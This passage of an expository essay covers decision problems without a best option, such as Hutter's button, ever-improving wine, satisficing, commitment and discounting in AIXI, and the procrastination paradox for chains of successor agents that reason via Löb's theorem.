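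In *Against Optimality*, a later paper on planning by robots and other autonomous agents, Pollock calls such a result absurd. In his example, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Delivering to the first is better because it is easier to reach. But delivering to the second and then recharging the battery is better still, and delivering to the first and then recharging is better than that. One can almost always improve a plan by adding another useful goal, so a rule that allows only the best plan would forbid nearly every plan. Pollock concludes that rational planning can't consist in finding the best plan.

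The dilemma also gives no guidance, because choosing a trust that pays out after 100 years violates the rule just as much as choosing one that never pays. Arntzenius and colleagues suggest that in such cases we stop asking what is rational and rank the choices instead. If God lets you choose how long to live, asking for two years is better than one, and three is better than two. Someone who believes in the dilemma could accept this ranking and add that some wrong choices are worse than others. But the ranking doesn't settle how many years to ask for.

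### Settling for good enough

Most people would drink the wine once it was very good. Philosophers call this satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough even though a better one is available. In *Acting and satisficing*, Tenenbaum describes a shopper who buys a pair of shoes in the second store he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens of other shoe stores, that one of them very probably sells a nicer and cheaper pair, and that he still has time to return the pair he bought. He replies that his shoes are good enough.

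With Hutter's button, an agent that considers 0.99 good enough could press at step 100 or at any later step, and each of these policies is near-optimal. But stopping at any of them is hard to justify, because a better option is available and the agent would give up nothing by taking it. The shopper can say that better shoes aren't worth an afternoon of searching, but then he is still maximizing, counting the time he spends. Tucker (2017) separates satisficers from people who want as much good as possible but sometimes turn down the better option because it conflicts with something else they care about, such as another person's rights. An agent with a bottle of EverBetter Wine has no such reason to settle for less. The objection that finding the best option is too demanding, which *We Are Optimizers* tries to answer, doesn't help either, because the agent already knows every option and none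 is best.

A maximizer may have a reason to stop waiting when waiting is harmful. In Crooked Timber's *Gambling with the devil*, a person in hell may ask for release once, on any day. If they ask on day n, the devil tosses a coin n times and releases them if any toss lands heads, so the chance of release is $1 - 1/2^n$. Each day of waiting improves the odds but adds a day of torment. If losing were as bad as a million days of torment, the best day to ask would be day 19, because waiting for a twentieth toss would add one day of torment and save slightly less than one on average. But losing means endless torment. If the person treats that as infinitely bad, any improvement in the odds justifies another day, and they wait in hell forever.

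The objection that the agent would lose nothing by choosing the better option also applies too widely. Anyone who drinks EverBetter Wine could have had better wine by waiting another day, and would have lost nothing by waiting. If passing up such an option is always a mistake, then drinking the wine on any day is a mistake. A defender of satisficing could therefore allow it only where no best option exists, and still tell the shopper to keep looking.

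However, the permission has to apply to whole plans. At step 100, pressing the button is good enough, but so is waiting to press at step 101, and the same is true at every later step. An agent that is allowed to wait at each step can wait forever and receive nothing. If it judges whole plans, it can rule out never pressing, because that plan is not good enough. Alternatively, the rule could require it to press as soon as the reward reaches 0.99.

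Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Arntzenius and colleagues think "pick a large number" is useful but vague advice when utility has an upper limit, but not useful when utility grows in proportion to the length of life, unless one stipulates a threshold. They are less worried about what would make an agent pick one number over another, since Buridan's ass, a donkey standing between two equally good bales of hay, will go to one of them rather than starve.

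### Committing to a plan

The agent could also choose a date in advance and bind itself to it. Arntzenius and colleagues study this kind of commitment with a puzzle in which considering later choices is not enough to avoid disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may eat whichever she takes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She cares most about staying, and then about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking piece 1 is better than refusing it, because it gives her more apple and never changes whether she has to leave. The same is true of every piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

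Arntzenius and colleagues say that if Eve makes all her choices at once, rationality doesn't require her to take each piece. They compare her with someone choosing an outfit from finitely many clothes. The green pants go better than any other pair with every combination of the other clothes. Since there are finitely many outfits, one must be the best, and it must include the green pants, because swapping them into any outfit without them would improve it. This argument depends on there being a best option, and Eve has none, since she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece.

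If Eve chooses one piece at a time, what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself. If she can irrevocably commit to taking only the first million pieces, she will stay in the Garden, although committing to a million and one would have been better. If she can always change her mind, the plan is useless, because after a million pieces she still does better by taking another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is certain her present choice won't influence her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. On their view, her suffering comes from her inability to bind herself rather than from irrationality.

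They defend this with a version in which infinitely many advisors sit in separate cubicles, and each decides about one piece for Eve's benefit. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. Some decision theorists would object that if the advisors are alike, his refusal is evidence that the others will refuse too, which gives him a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues reject that reason because he can't cause the others to refuse.

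Their conclusion about Eve doesn't apply to the wine, because taking a piece is better for Eve whatever she does later, while waiting to drink the wine is better only if the agent drinks it later. So the agent should open the bottle now if it is certain it would otherwise never drink, and wait if it is certain it will drink tomorrow. As with Hutter's button, every deterministic plan includes at least one day when the agent has no reason to follow it.

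Fred, a man they discuss in a footnote, is a better parallel to an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting. He must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent every time, and he always says "0". If he could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start to say "1" each time, they consider him irrational for not doing so. If he could not, they consider none of his decisions irrational, because they judge the rationality of a series of choices only by the standards for each choice.

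This last view is open to dispute, because choices that look reasonable one at a time can combine badly even when nothing infinite is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* considers Abraham, who can refuse to set out for the mountain, turn back at its foot or sacrifice Isaac. Refusing to set out is better than turning back, but perhaps neither is comparable with sacrificing Isaac. Abraham could then reasonably set out and later turn back, even though staying at home would have been better. Someone who judges whole plans can criticize the combination without finding fault with either choice.

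Pollock also holds that agents should choose between plans rather than individual actions, and that an action is rational when it belongs to a rationally chosen plan. On this view, an agent that planned to drink the wine after 100 years has a reason to open it then. However, Pollock says that an agent choosing between two overall plans should take the one with the higher expected value, so once the agent thinks of waiting 101 years, it has a reason to change its plan. It will drink the wine only if it stops considering later dates or can no longer change its mind.

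Binding must also be very reliable to help Eve. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if she had an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece against her plan, she would take infinitely many with probability 1. Such lapses would help with the wine, because an agent that intended to wait forever but had the same small chance each day of opening the bottle by accident would be certain to open it eventually.

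### Faults in the problem itself

One might object that no real agent faces such a choice, because no wine improves forever and no drinker lives forever. Arntzenius and colleagues accept a ban on infinite decisions only as a last resort, because they consider it ad hoc and it wouldn't explain what the different puzzles have in common. But they agree that some of the puzzles omit necessary information. "Trumped", for example, doesn't specify whether God will make another offer if Trump declines one.

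The trust comes closest to a decision people actually make. Moller (2006), in *Should we let people starve*, argues that donors may have reason to delay if future lives count as much as present ones, there will still be people to save, and the same gift will save more of them later because aid becomes cheaper or invested money grows. He doubts that this obviously means delaying forever. Most easily preventable deaths may end within a few centuries, and nobody can be confident that a trust will pay out as intended in a thousand years. A donor may also dislike risk and prefer saving 100 people for certain to a 50 percent chance of saving 201. Still, Moller grants that endless delay might in principle turn out to be the most plausible consequence.

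Risk alone does not always stop the delay. Suppose the fund grows by 5 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing completely. Its expected value still rises by about 4 percent a year, so a donor who maximizes expected value keeps waiting, even though the fund has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 years. Waiting stops raising the expected value only when the yearly risk exceeds about 4.8 percent. *The philanthropist's paradox* restates the problem for a donor who gives future happiness its full weight, and offers no resolution. A trust that may pay out in parts at least avoids the worst outcome. If it gives away 1 percent of its money each year and the rest earns 5 percent, it helps people every year and still grows.

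When a button gives reward t if pressed at step t, the agent prefers pressing at each step to pressing at the one before, and ranks never pressing last. These preferences are consistent, and a contradiction appears only if we also require a best step. Some participants in online discussions of the button blame the specification, because it seems to require the agent to press at some time but later than any time.

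Another suggestion from these discussions is that agents choose strategies, never single steps. If every step looks the same to an agent, it can't decide to wait just once more, because it will make the same decision each time. It can only choose a probability p of pressing at each step. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\,p\,(1-p)^{t-1} = \frac{1}{p},$$

which is 100 for p = 0.01 and 1,000 for p = 0.001. A smaller p is always better, but p = 0 gives nothing, so the agent now has the same difficulty in choosing p. A designer can avoid it by changing the objective, for example by discounting later rewards, but this leaves open what an agent with the original objective should do.

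## Changes to the objective that make the agent act

An agent that discounts later rewards presses Hutter's button after finitely many steps, and the discount factor γ determines how many. With weights $\gamma^k$, pressing at step k is worth $\gamma^k (k-1)/k$. At step k, the agent gains by waiting one more step if

$$\gamma\,\frac{k}{k+1} > \frac{k-1}{k}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad (1-\gamma)\,k^2 < 1, \quad \text{or} \quad k < \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\gamma}}.$$

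The value of pressing therefore rises until this point and then falls, so the agent presses at the first step at or above the threshold.

| γ | Presses at step | Reward received | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 | about 0.814 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.99 | about 0.980 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 | 0.999 | about 0.998 |

As γ tends to 1, the reward, which is about $1 - \sqrt{1-\gamma}$, and the discounted value both tend to 1. But at any fixed step, the agent waits once γ is close enough to 1. At step 500, for example, it waits for every γ above 0.999996. The limit policy therefore never presses. Hutter warns that letting γ tend to 1 can produce a very poor policy, just as letting the horizon grow can. The designer has to fix γ in advance, and Hutter asks how to choose it.

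Discounting also works for Hutter's holiday example. With γ = 0.99, the agent does best by working for 11 days, resting for 121 and starting again, which gives it a reward on 11 days out of 12. But the same agent would prefer a reward of 0.05 now to a reward of 1 in 300 steps. It may also stop learning too early. Hutter notes that when an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose odds it doesn't know, even the best discounted policy can get stuck on an inferior machine, for every γ below 1.

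Slower discounts avoid that problem because the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Early on, however, it still looks just a few steps ahead. With weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, pressing the button at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0, 1/12, 1/18 and 3/80 after discounting, so the agent presses at step 2 and receives only 0.5.

An older agent waits longer. Suppose the button appears only after step 1,000, and pressing it at the jth step after that gives a reward of (j − 1)/j. The agent presses at the 23rd step and receives a reward of about 0.957. If the button appears after a million steps, the agent presses at the 708th step and receives about 0.9986.

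### Known and uncertain lifetimes

An agent with a known lifetime of m steps presses at step m, so it gets nothing if its operators switch it off one step early.

Hutter points out that geometric discounting is appropriate if the agent survives each step with probability γ, because the weight on each reward is then the probability that the agent survives to receive it. Suppose the agent has a 1 percent chance of shutting down at each step, and so lives about 100 steps on average. If it plans for exactly 100 steps and therefore presses at step 100, it has about a 37 percent chance of surviving to press, and its expected reward is about 0.36. If it presses at step 10, its expected reward is about 0.81.

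This argument depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to live forever. Suppose it is 99.9 percent certain that nothing will ever shut it down, and otherwise expects a 1 percent risk at each step. Pressing at step k then has an expected reward of

$$(0.999 + 0.001 \cdot 0.99^k)\,\frac{k-1}{k}.$$

Waiting one more step gains about $1/k^2$ and loses less than $0.00001 \cdot 0.99^k$. The gain is larger than the loss at every step, so again there is no best time to press.

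AIXI's own beliefs may include such a risk, because some programs in its mixture stop producing observations and rewards. Some researchers interpret the resulting missing probability as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for equating the two. As AIXI survives, programs that have stopped drop out of the mixture, so the remaining risk may be too small to make it press the button.

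### A limit on the total reward

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define an agent's intelligence as its expected total reward in all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They wanted to keep γ out of the definition, since each value of γ would give a different measure of intelligence. Discounting, they observe, does two jobs: it keeps the sum of rewards finite, and it settles how much early rewards count compared with late ones. They propose to drop it and admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that

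$$V = \mathbb{E}\,(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \cdots) \le 1.$$

Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward keeps the sum finite but doesn't make the agent prefer early rewards. Hutter's button already satisfies this limit and still has no best policy. Legg and Hutter suggest viewing the preference for early rewards as already built into the environment's rewards, but their condition doesn't require the environment to include it.

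*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) mentions a stricter rule that does make the agent act, under which the nth reward must lie between −2⁻ⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ. If we shrink the reward for pressing the button at step $k$ to $2^{-k}(k-1)/k$ to fit this rule, the agent presses at step 2. However, this is the same as discounting with γ = 1/2, except that the environment applies the discount.

The limit on total reward does help AIXI, because without it every policy has an infinite expected total. If every environment in the mixture gives at most 1 in total, AIXI can at least compare its actions. The limit also means that an environment can no longer give a reward of 1 for every chess game won. It could give 1/2 for the first win, 1/4 for the second and so on, but someone has to choose how fast the rewards shrink.

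The lack of a best policy also matters less for measuring intelligence than for designing an agent. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) likewise leaves discounting to the environments and considers only environments in which every agent's value is defined. Such a measure can give 0.99 to an agent that presses at step 100 and 0 to one that never presses, even if no agent is best. But AIXI is defined as the agent that maximizes the score, so its definition requires a best agent.

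### Comparing running totals

Stricter criteria can compare infinite streams of reward without discounting them. Legg and Hutter describe two agents whose ranking by total reward changes over time. One receives 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, receiving 0.2 per step on average, and then receives 1 at every step. After 100 steps, their totals are 90 and 36. After 640 steps, both have 576, and the explorer is ahead from then on.

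A policy overtakes another if its running total is ahead from some step onwards. It is overtaking optimal if, for every other policy, there is a step after which its running total is never behind that policy's. With the button that starts a stream of 1s, an agent that presses at step k has a total of n − k + 1 after n ≥ k steps. From step k onwards, pressing at step 1 is therefore k − 1 ahead of pressing at step k. All these policies have the same limit average, but only pressing at step 1 is overtaking optimal.

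The bias of a policy measures the same advantage as a single number. If the policy has a limit average g and its total after n steps is $S_n$, the bias is

$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\,(S_n - n g),$$

where that limit exists. For the button with a stream of 1s, g = 1 and the bias is 1 − k, which is highest for k = 1. Designers can use bias to break ties between policies that all have the best average.

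Blackwell optimality uses discounting without choosing a particular γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some $\gamma_0 < 1$ such that the policy is optimal for every γ between $\gamma_0$ and 1. Pressing at step k to get the stream of 1s has a discounted value of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This is highest at k = 1 for every γ, so pressing immediately is Blackwell optimal.

None of the criteria gives an answer for Hutter's original button. Pressing at step k + 1 instead of step k eventually puts the agent's running total permanently ahead by 1/(k(k + 1)). Waiting one more step therefore overtakes any policy that presses, and pressing at any step after the first overtakes never pressing. The average reward is always 0, so the bias of pressing at step k is the total reward, (k − 1)/k, which has no maximum. Pressing at step k is not Blackwell optimal either, because pressing at step k + 1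 is better for every γ above $1 - 1/k^2$.

| What pressing at step k gives | Overtaking optimal | Best bias | Blackwell optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reward of 1 | Any step | Any step | Step 1 |
| A reward of 1 at every step from k | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| A single reward of (k − 1)/k | No policy | No policy | No policy |
| A reward of (k − 1)/k at every step from k | No policy | No policy | No policy |

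In the first row, an agent that takes the reward at step 10 has the same total by then as one that took it at step 1, so only Blackwell optimality rules out the delay. In the last row, no policy attains the best average, so there are no tied best policies to compare by bias. An agent that presses at step 11 instead of step 10 has a lower total at first, but a higher one from step 110 onwards.

Overtaking can also leave simple choices undecided. Suppose an agent can choose only between the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, repeated forever, and 0, 1, 1, 0, repeated forever. The first running total is ahead after step 1, behind after step 3, ahead after step 5 and so on, so neither choice is overtaking optimal. The first has a higher discounted value by

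$$\frac{\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}{1+\gamma^2},$$

which is positive for every γ below 1, so it is Blackwell optimal.

Bias is also hard to define in general environments. Hutter, who calls it differential gain, says that one can define it in Markov decision processes where every policy eventually circulates among the same states. Elsewhere, the difference $S_n - ng$ may keep oscillating, which he considers the main difficulty. He accepts infinite values because one can still rank them. But in the holiday example, every policy with the best average has a bias of minus infinity, so bias cannot rank these policies. The agent can reach an average of 1 only by working on infinitely many days, and each workday lowers $S_n - n$ by 1.

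### Making a near-optimal plan once

A designer can keep total reward as the objective if the agent chooses a near-optimal plan, such as pressing at step 100, and then sticks to it.

The agent can still switch to better plans if it requires a minimum improvement, such as 0.01 more reward. Each switch then raises the planned reward by at least 0.01, and no plan gives more than 1, so the agent can switch at most 100 times. After the last switch, it presses the button at the step it has chosen. This wouldn't work for the button that gives a reward of t at step t, because waiting one more step always adds 1.

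Choosing a near-optimal action afresh at each step is much less safe. If we call an action near-optimal when it lowers the best achievable value by less than some margin ε, then waiting in front of Hutter's button is near-optimal at every step, however small ε is and even if it shrinks over time. Waiting doesn't lower this value at all, because the agent can still press later. A near-optimal plan, by contrast, has to include a press.

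### A near-optimal AIXI that a computer can approximate

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Jan Leike and Hutter combine a margin with discounting to get a version of AIXI that a computer can approach by calculating for longer and longer. Exact AIXI is too hard to compute this way, partly because the computer may never be able to tell whether two actions have exactly the same value or one is very slightly better. An agent that only has to come within ε of the optimal value doesn't have to distinguish these cases.

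Leike and Hutter also change how AIXI counts reward in environments that may end. The older definition includes only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the older definition, AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter's version includes every reward the agent receives, so AIXI chooses the first.

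With both changes, a near-optimal AIXI is limit computable. This means a program can make a series of guesses about the next action that eventually settles on the right one, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled. For an informed agent in an environment that never ends, an ordinary program is enough if the discount is computable. The program can ignore rewards so far away that their remaining weight is less than ε/2. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it needs to look 528 steps ahead.

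The margin has to be small compared with 1 − γ, or the agent may never press the button. Leike and Hutter scale values so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is then worth at most 0.01, so an agent that never presses the button is within 0.01 of optimal.

The proof in the 2015 paper also has a gap. At each step, its policy estimates the value of each action afresh to within ε/2 and takes the action with the highest estimate. This limits the loss from any one action, but small losses can add up. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.002 and the version of the button that gives a reward of either 0 or 1, pressing and waiting both have a value of at least 0.009 and less than 0.01 from step 10 onwards. The estimate for both can then be 0.009, and if the agent breaks ties in favour of waiting, it never presses. At the first step, this policy falls short of the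 optimal value by about 0.0082, roughly four times the permitted margin of ε.

The theorem itself is easy to fix. With geometric discounting, multiplying the tolerance for each action by 1 − γ is enough. With any other discount, the tolerance can halve at every step, so the losses total at most ε. This works because a discounted agent loses some value whenever it waits too long. No tolerance is strict enough to make the undiscounted agent press, because it loses no value by delaying.

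### The time-scale objection

Hutter objects that "every damping introduces a time scale". With geometric discounting, the scale is 1/(1 − γ), and the agent waits at the button for about 1/√(1 − γ) steps. He presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, so having to choose γ is a drawback.

Hutter's first reply is to use weights of $k^{-\alpha}$. The weight at step 2k is then always the same fraction of the weight at step k, so the agent looks ahead in proportion to its age and has no fixed time scale. Hutter finds this appealing because people of age k usually don't plan for more than about the next k years. He thinks it might be enough in practice, but on theoretical grounds he is uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start. The designer would also have to choose α, although with the original button the agent presses at step 2 for every α above 1.

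Hutter prefers to weight the reward at step k by $2^{-K(k)}$, where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number k. The weights of this "universal discount" have a finite sum, and the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wants a less patient agent can make the environment's later rewards smaller.

The universal discount also makes the agent press the button, because the weights tend to 0 and so some step must be best. But the weights don't fall steadily. Step 1,048,576 has a larger weight than most steps near it, because 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$ and a much shorter program can output it than most numbers of similar size. An agent that first meets the button near step 1,048,000 might wait until step 1,048,576 just because that number is easy to describe. The waiting time would also depend on the programming language.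 AIXI already needs a choice of language, so Hutter's reply adds no new parameter, but the timing is still arbitrary.

### Utility without discount weights

The utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter use for AIXI need no discount weights, but they must be continuous to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The utility function in the undiscounted button example is not continuous.

If the utility function is continuous, the utility of pressing the button must approach the utility of never pressing it as the press is delayed further, because histories with later and later presses approach the history with no press. If never pressing is worth 0, the utility of a late press must shrink towards 0, which penalizes delay much as discounting does. If the utility of a late press rises towards 1, never pressing must also be worth 1, so waiting forever is optimal.

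A continuous utility function also sets a time scale. If there are finitely many actions and observations, the set of infinite histories is compact, so the function is uniformly continuous. This means that for any margin, such as 0.01, there is a step after which nothing that happens can change the utility by more than that margin. The utility function fixes this step in advance, whether it is step 500 or step one billion.

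The requirement is stricter than necessary in some cases. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses a button and 0 if it never does. This function isn't continuous, yet pressing at any step is optimal. Wyeth and Hutter say they intend to study a larger class of utility functions.

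## Agents that trust their successors: the procrastination paradox

If the only goal is for somebody to press a button at some step, a single agent can press it at once, because every step is as good as any other. The procrastination paradox arises when an endless line of agents shares this goal and each of them acts on formal proofs. Agent 1 exists at step 1, agent 2 at step 2 and so on. They may be separate machines, or one machine that keeps rewriting its own program. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

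Agent 1 can reason about agent 2 as follows:

1. Agent 2 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 2 leaves it alone, then agent 2 has proved that a later agent will press it.
3. Whatever agent 2 proves is true.
4. So agent 2 or a later agent will press the button.

Agent 1 therefore does not press the button. Agent 2 reasons the same way about agent 3, agent 3 about agent 4, and so on forever, so no agent ever presses the button, although every agent has proved that some agent will.

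An agent that waits at Hutter's button correctly believes that it could still collect the reward. The agents in this chain of successors hold a stronger, false belief that one of them will press the button. The mistake must come from line 3, because the first two lines only restate the rule that the agents follow. But an agent that gives up line 3 has trouble building any successor.

### Why an agent needs to trust its successor

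An agent that builds a successor, or improves its own program, has to judge whether the result will serve its goal. It usually can't predict each of the successor's actions, because a successor that finds better actions than its builder will take some that the builder did not think of. The builder therefore needs a general reason to think that the successor's decisions will be good. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call the problem of reasoning about and trusting agents much smarter than oneself Vingean reflection.

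Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, look for such a reason in formal logic. They study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which then approve further agents, repeating the pattern like tiles on a floor. Each agent takes an action b only if it can prove that b leads to its goal G, written b → G.

Suppose that the parent uses a theory T, meaning a set of axioms from which it derives proofs, and the child uses a theory T′. The parent can see from the child's program that the child will act only on a proof. To conclude that the child's actions will lead to the goal, it needs to prove

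$$\Box_{T'}(b \to G) \;\to\; (b \to G) \qquad \text{for every action } b,$$

where $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ means "T′ proves φ". This is a statement of arithmetic. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains how to give every sentence and every proof a code number, so that "T′ proves φ" means that some number is the code of a proof of φ. One theory trusts another if it proves $\Box_{T'}\varphi \to \varphi$ for every sentence φ, not just for sentences about the child's actions. The theories here all contain Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

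### Löb's theorem

The simplest plan is for the child to use the same theory as its parent. Then T has to trust itself, which Martin Löb's 1955 theorem makes impossible for any consistent theory that contains PA. The theorem states that if T proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. In words, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ":

$$\psi \;\leftrightarrow\; (\Box\psi \to \varphi).$$

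Suppose that T proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. We can then argue as follows.

1. If T proves ψ, then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", because that is what ψ means.
2. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it does, because checking a given proof is a mechanical task.
3. Putting these together, if T proves ψ, then T proves φ. PA is strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so T proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
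4. By assumption T proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it also proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
5. But that is ψ. So T proves ψ, hence $\Box\psi$, and therefore φ.

If T trusted itself, this argument would prove every φ, including 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent. The case 0 = 1 also gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

Giving the child a stronger theory leads to the same problem, because if T trusted a theory that it could show to contain all of T's axioms, T would also trust itself. The parent can therefore trust only a theory that is weaker than its own in some respect, even though it presumably wanted a more capable successor.

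Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, shows that this causes trouble even without self-modification. A machine M may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same axioms and asks it to look for a proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, M still can't act, because it can't infer that A is true from the fact that A is provable. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. M can also get stuck without an assistant, if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is astronomically long.

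One could give the agents an axiom stating that they can trust future versions of themselves that use the same proof system. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) tried this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* and found the axiom too powerful. They used a version of the procrastination paradox to show that it can justify "blatantly terrible decisions". When they based their agents on ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, their proof failed.

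### Hierarchies of trust that run out

Trust in a weaker theory causes no problem. Let $PA_0$ be Peano arithmetic, let $PA_1$ be $PA_0$ plus axioms of trust in $PA_0$, let $PA_2$ be $PA_1$ plus axioms of trust in $PA_1$, and so on. Each theory adds only true axioms, so all of them are sound. An agent that uses $PA_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $PA_9$, which can approve one that uses $PA_8$. After ten handovers, the current agent uses $PA_0$ and has no weaker theory in the sequence to give to a successor.

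Starting with a stronger theory does not remove the limit. An agent that uses a theory containing every $PA_n$ can trust a successor that uses any one of them, but it must still pick one. If it picks $PA_{1000}$, the line can continue for another 1,000 handovers. One can add still higher levels, numbered by ordinals, which extend counting past all finite numbers. However, every descending sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, so the line must still end, though the first agents can make it as long as they choose.

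With such a hierarchy, one of the agents does press the button. Suppose there are m agents and the last one uses PA. It can prove that nobody comes after it, and PA is consistent, so it can't also prove that a later agent will press, and it presses the button itself. The agent before it trusts PA, works out that the last agent will press, and waits. All the earlier agents wait too. With 100 agents, the button is therefore pressed at step 100, which is also when an agent with a horizon of 100 presses Hutter's button. Adding agents delays the press, as extending the horizon did.

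Agents without any trust do better at this particular task. Suppose an endless line of agents all use the same consistent theory T. A later agent presses only if T fails to prove something. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in T that a later agent will press would also prove T consistent, and T can't prove its own consistency. So no agent can justify waiting, and agent 1 presses at once. All the others press too, which is unnecessary but harmless. However, none of these agents could approve its successor by the tiling rule.

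### The Procrastination Theorem

An endless line of trusting agents needs an endless sequence of theories $T_1, T_2, T_3, \ldots$, each trusting the next. No theory has to trust itself, so Löb's theorem does not immediately rule out such a sequence. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found one and showed that its theories are consistent, provided that ZFC is.

Consistency was not enough. In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, held a workshop on these questions. Yudkowsky's short write-up from the workshop, *The Procrastination Paradox*, gives a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem. If every theory in an endless sequence extends PA and proves the next one sound, then none of the theories is true of the ordinary natural numbers.

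The button gives a proof. It assumes that a single program can list the axioms of all the theories, so that one can talk about the whole sequence in arithmetic. Agents that construct their successors' theories by a fixed recipe meet this condition. Let P(i) mean that agent i presses, and let each agent press exactly when its theory does not prove that a later agent presses:

$$P(i) \;\leftrightarrow\; \neg\,\Box_{T_i}\bigl(\exists j > i:\ P(j)\bigr).$$

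P appears on both sides, but the method that produced Löb's sentence ψ also produces a formula P with this property.

Now use only the axioms of $T_i$. If agent i + 1 presses, then some agent after i presses. If agent i + 1 does not press, then by its rule $T_{i+1}$ proves that some agent after i + 1 presses. Because $T_i$ trusts $T_{i+1}$, it follows that some agent after i + 1 does press. In both cases some agent after i presses, so

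$$T_i \ \text{ proves } \ \exists j > i:\ P(j).$$

This is true for every i, so by the rule no agent ever presses. Every $T_i$ has proved a false statement about the natural numbers, so no $T_i$ is sound.

If all the agents' theories are sound, some agent will press the button. Either agent 1 presses it, or agent 1 has proved that a later agent will, and what it proved is true because its theory is sound. A designer can't build an endless line of agents in which every theory is sound and fully trusts the next.

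The theories are consistent even though they prove the false statement that some agent presses. At step 57, for example, $T_{57}$ proves that a later agent will press, so agent 57 waits, and every theory in the sequence can prove that it waits by checking $T_{57}$'s proof. The same is true of every other step. $T_1$ therefore proves of each particular agent that it does not press, and also proves that some agent does. A formal proof can use only finitely many of these statements, and no finite number of them contradicts the claim that some other agent presses.

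Logicians describe this situation with nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms of PA but contain extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a model, it can be true that the button is pressed because the press happens at one of the extra numbers. The theorem implies that the theories have only nonstandard models. Agents that live through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on never reach the extra numbers, so for them a press there is equivalent to no press.

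### Trusting only that the next theory is consistent

A designer can keep an endless line of sound theories by asking for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, builds one in another note from the 2013 workshop, based on work with Paul Christiano. The theories, here called $F_0, F_1, F_2$ and so on, are

$$F_n = PA + \bigl[\,\psi(n) \to \mathrm{Con}(F_{n+1})\,\bigr],$$

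where Con(F) means that F is consistent and ψ(n) now means that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n. For any particular n, PA can prove it by decoding n and checking, so $F_n$ proves that $F_{n+1}$ is consistent.

The construction needs the condition ψ(n), even though it is true for every n, because PA can prove it only for one number at a time. To prove it for all n, PA would have to prove that ZFC is consistent, which it can't do. Fallenstein notes that if PA could prove that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, an argument like Löb's would show that $F_0$ is inconsistent.

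The condition also lets us prove that the theories are consistent. Suppose first that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code number of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, the extra axiom of $F_n$ has no effect, and $F_n$ is just PA. $F_{n-1}$ then amounts to PA + Con(PA), $F_{n-2}$ to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on back to $F_0$. This is a finite hierarchy like the earlier ones, and ZFC proves that all its members are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, $F_0$ is consistent.

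Suppose $F_0$ were inconsistent. ZFC could then prove that $F_0$ is inconsistent, and from this prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, $F_0$ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If $F_{n+1}$ were inconsistent, $F_n$ would prove both that $F_{n+1}$ is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so $F_n$ would be inconsistent too. The theories are also sound, since the only axiom each adds to PA is true.

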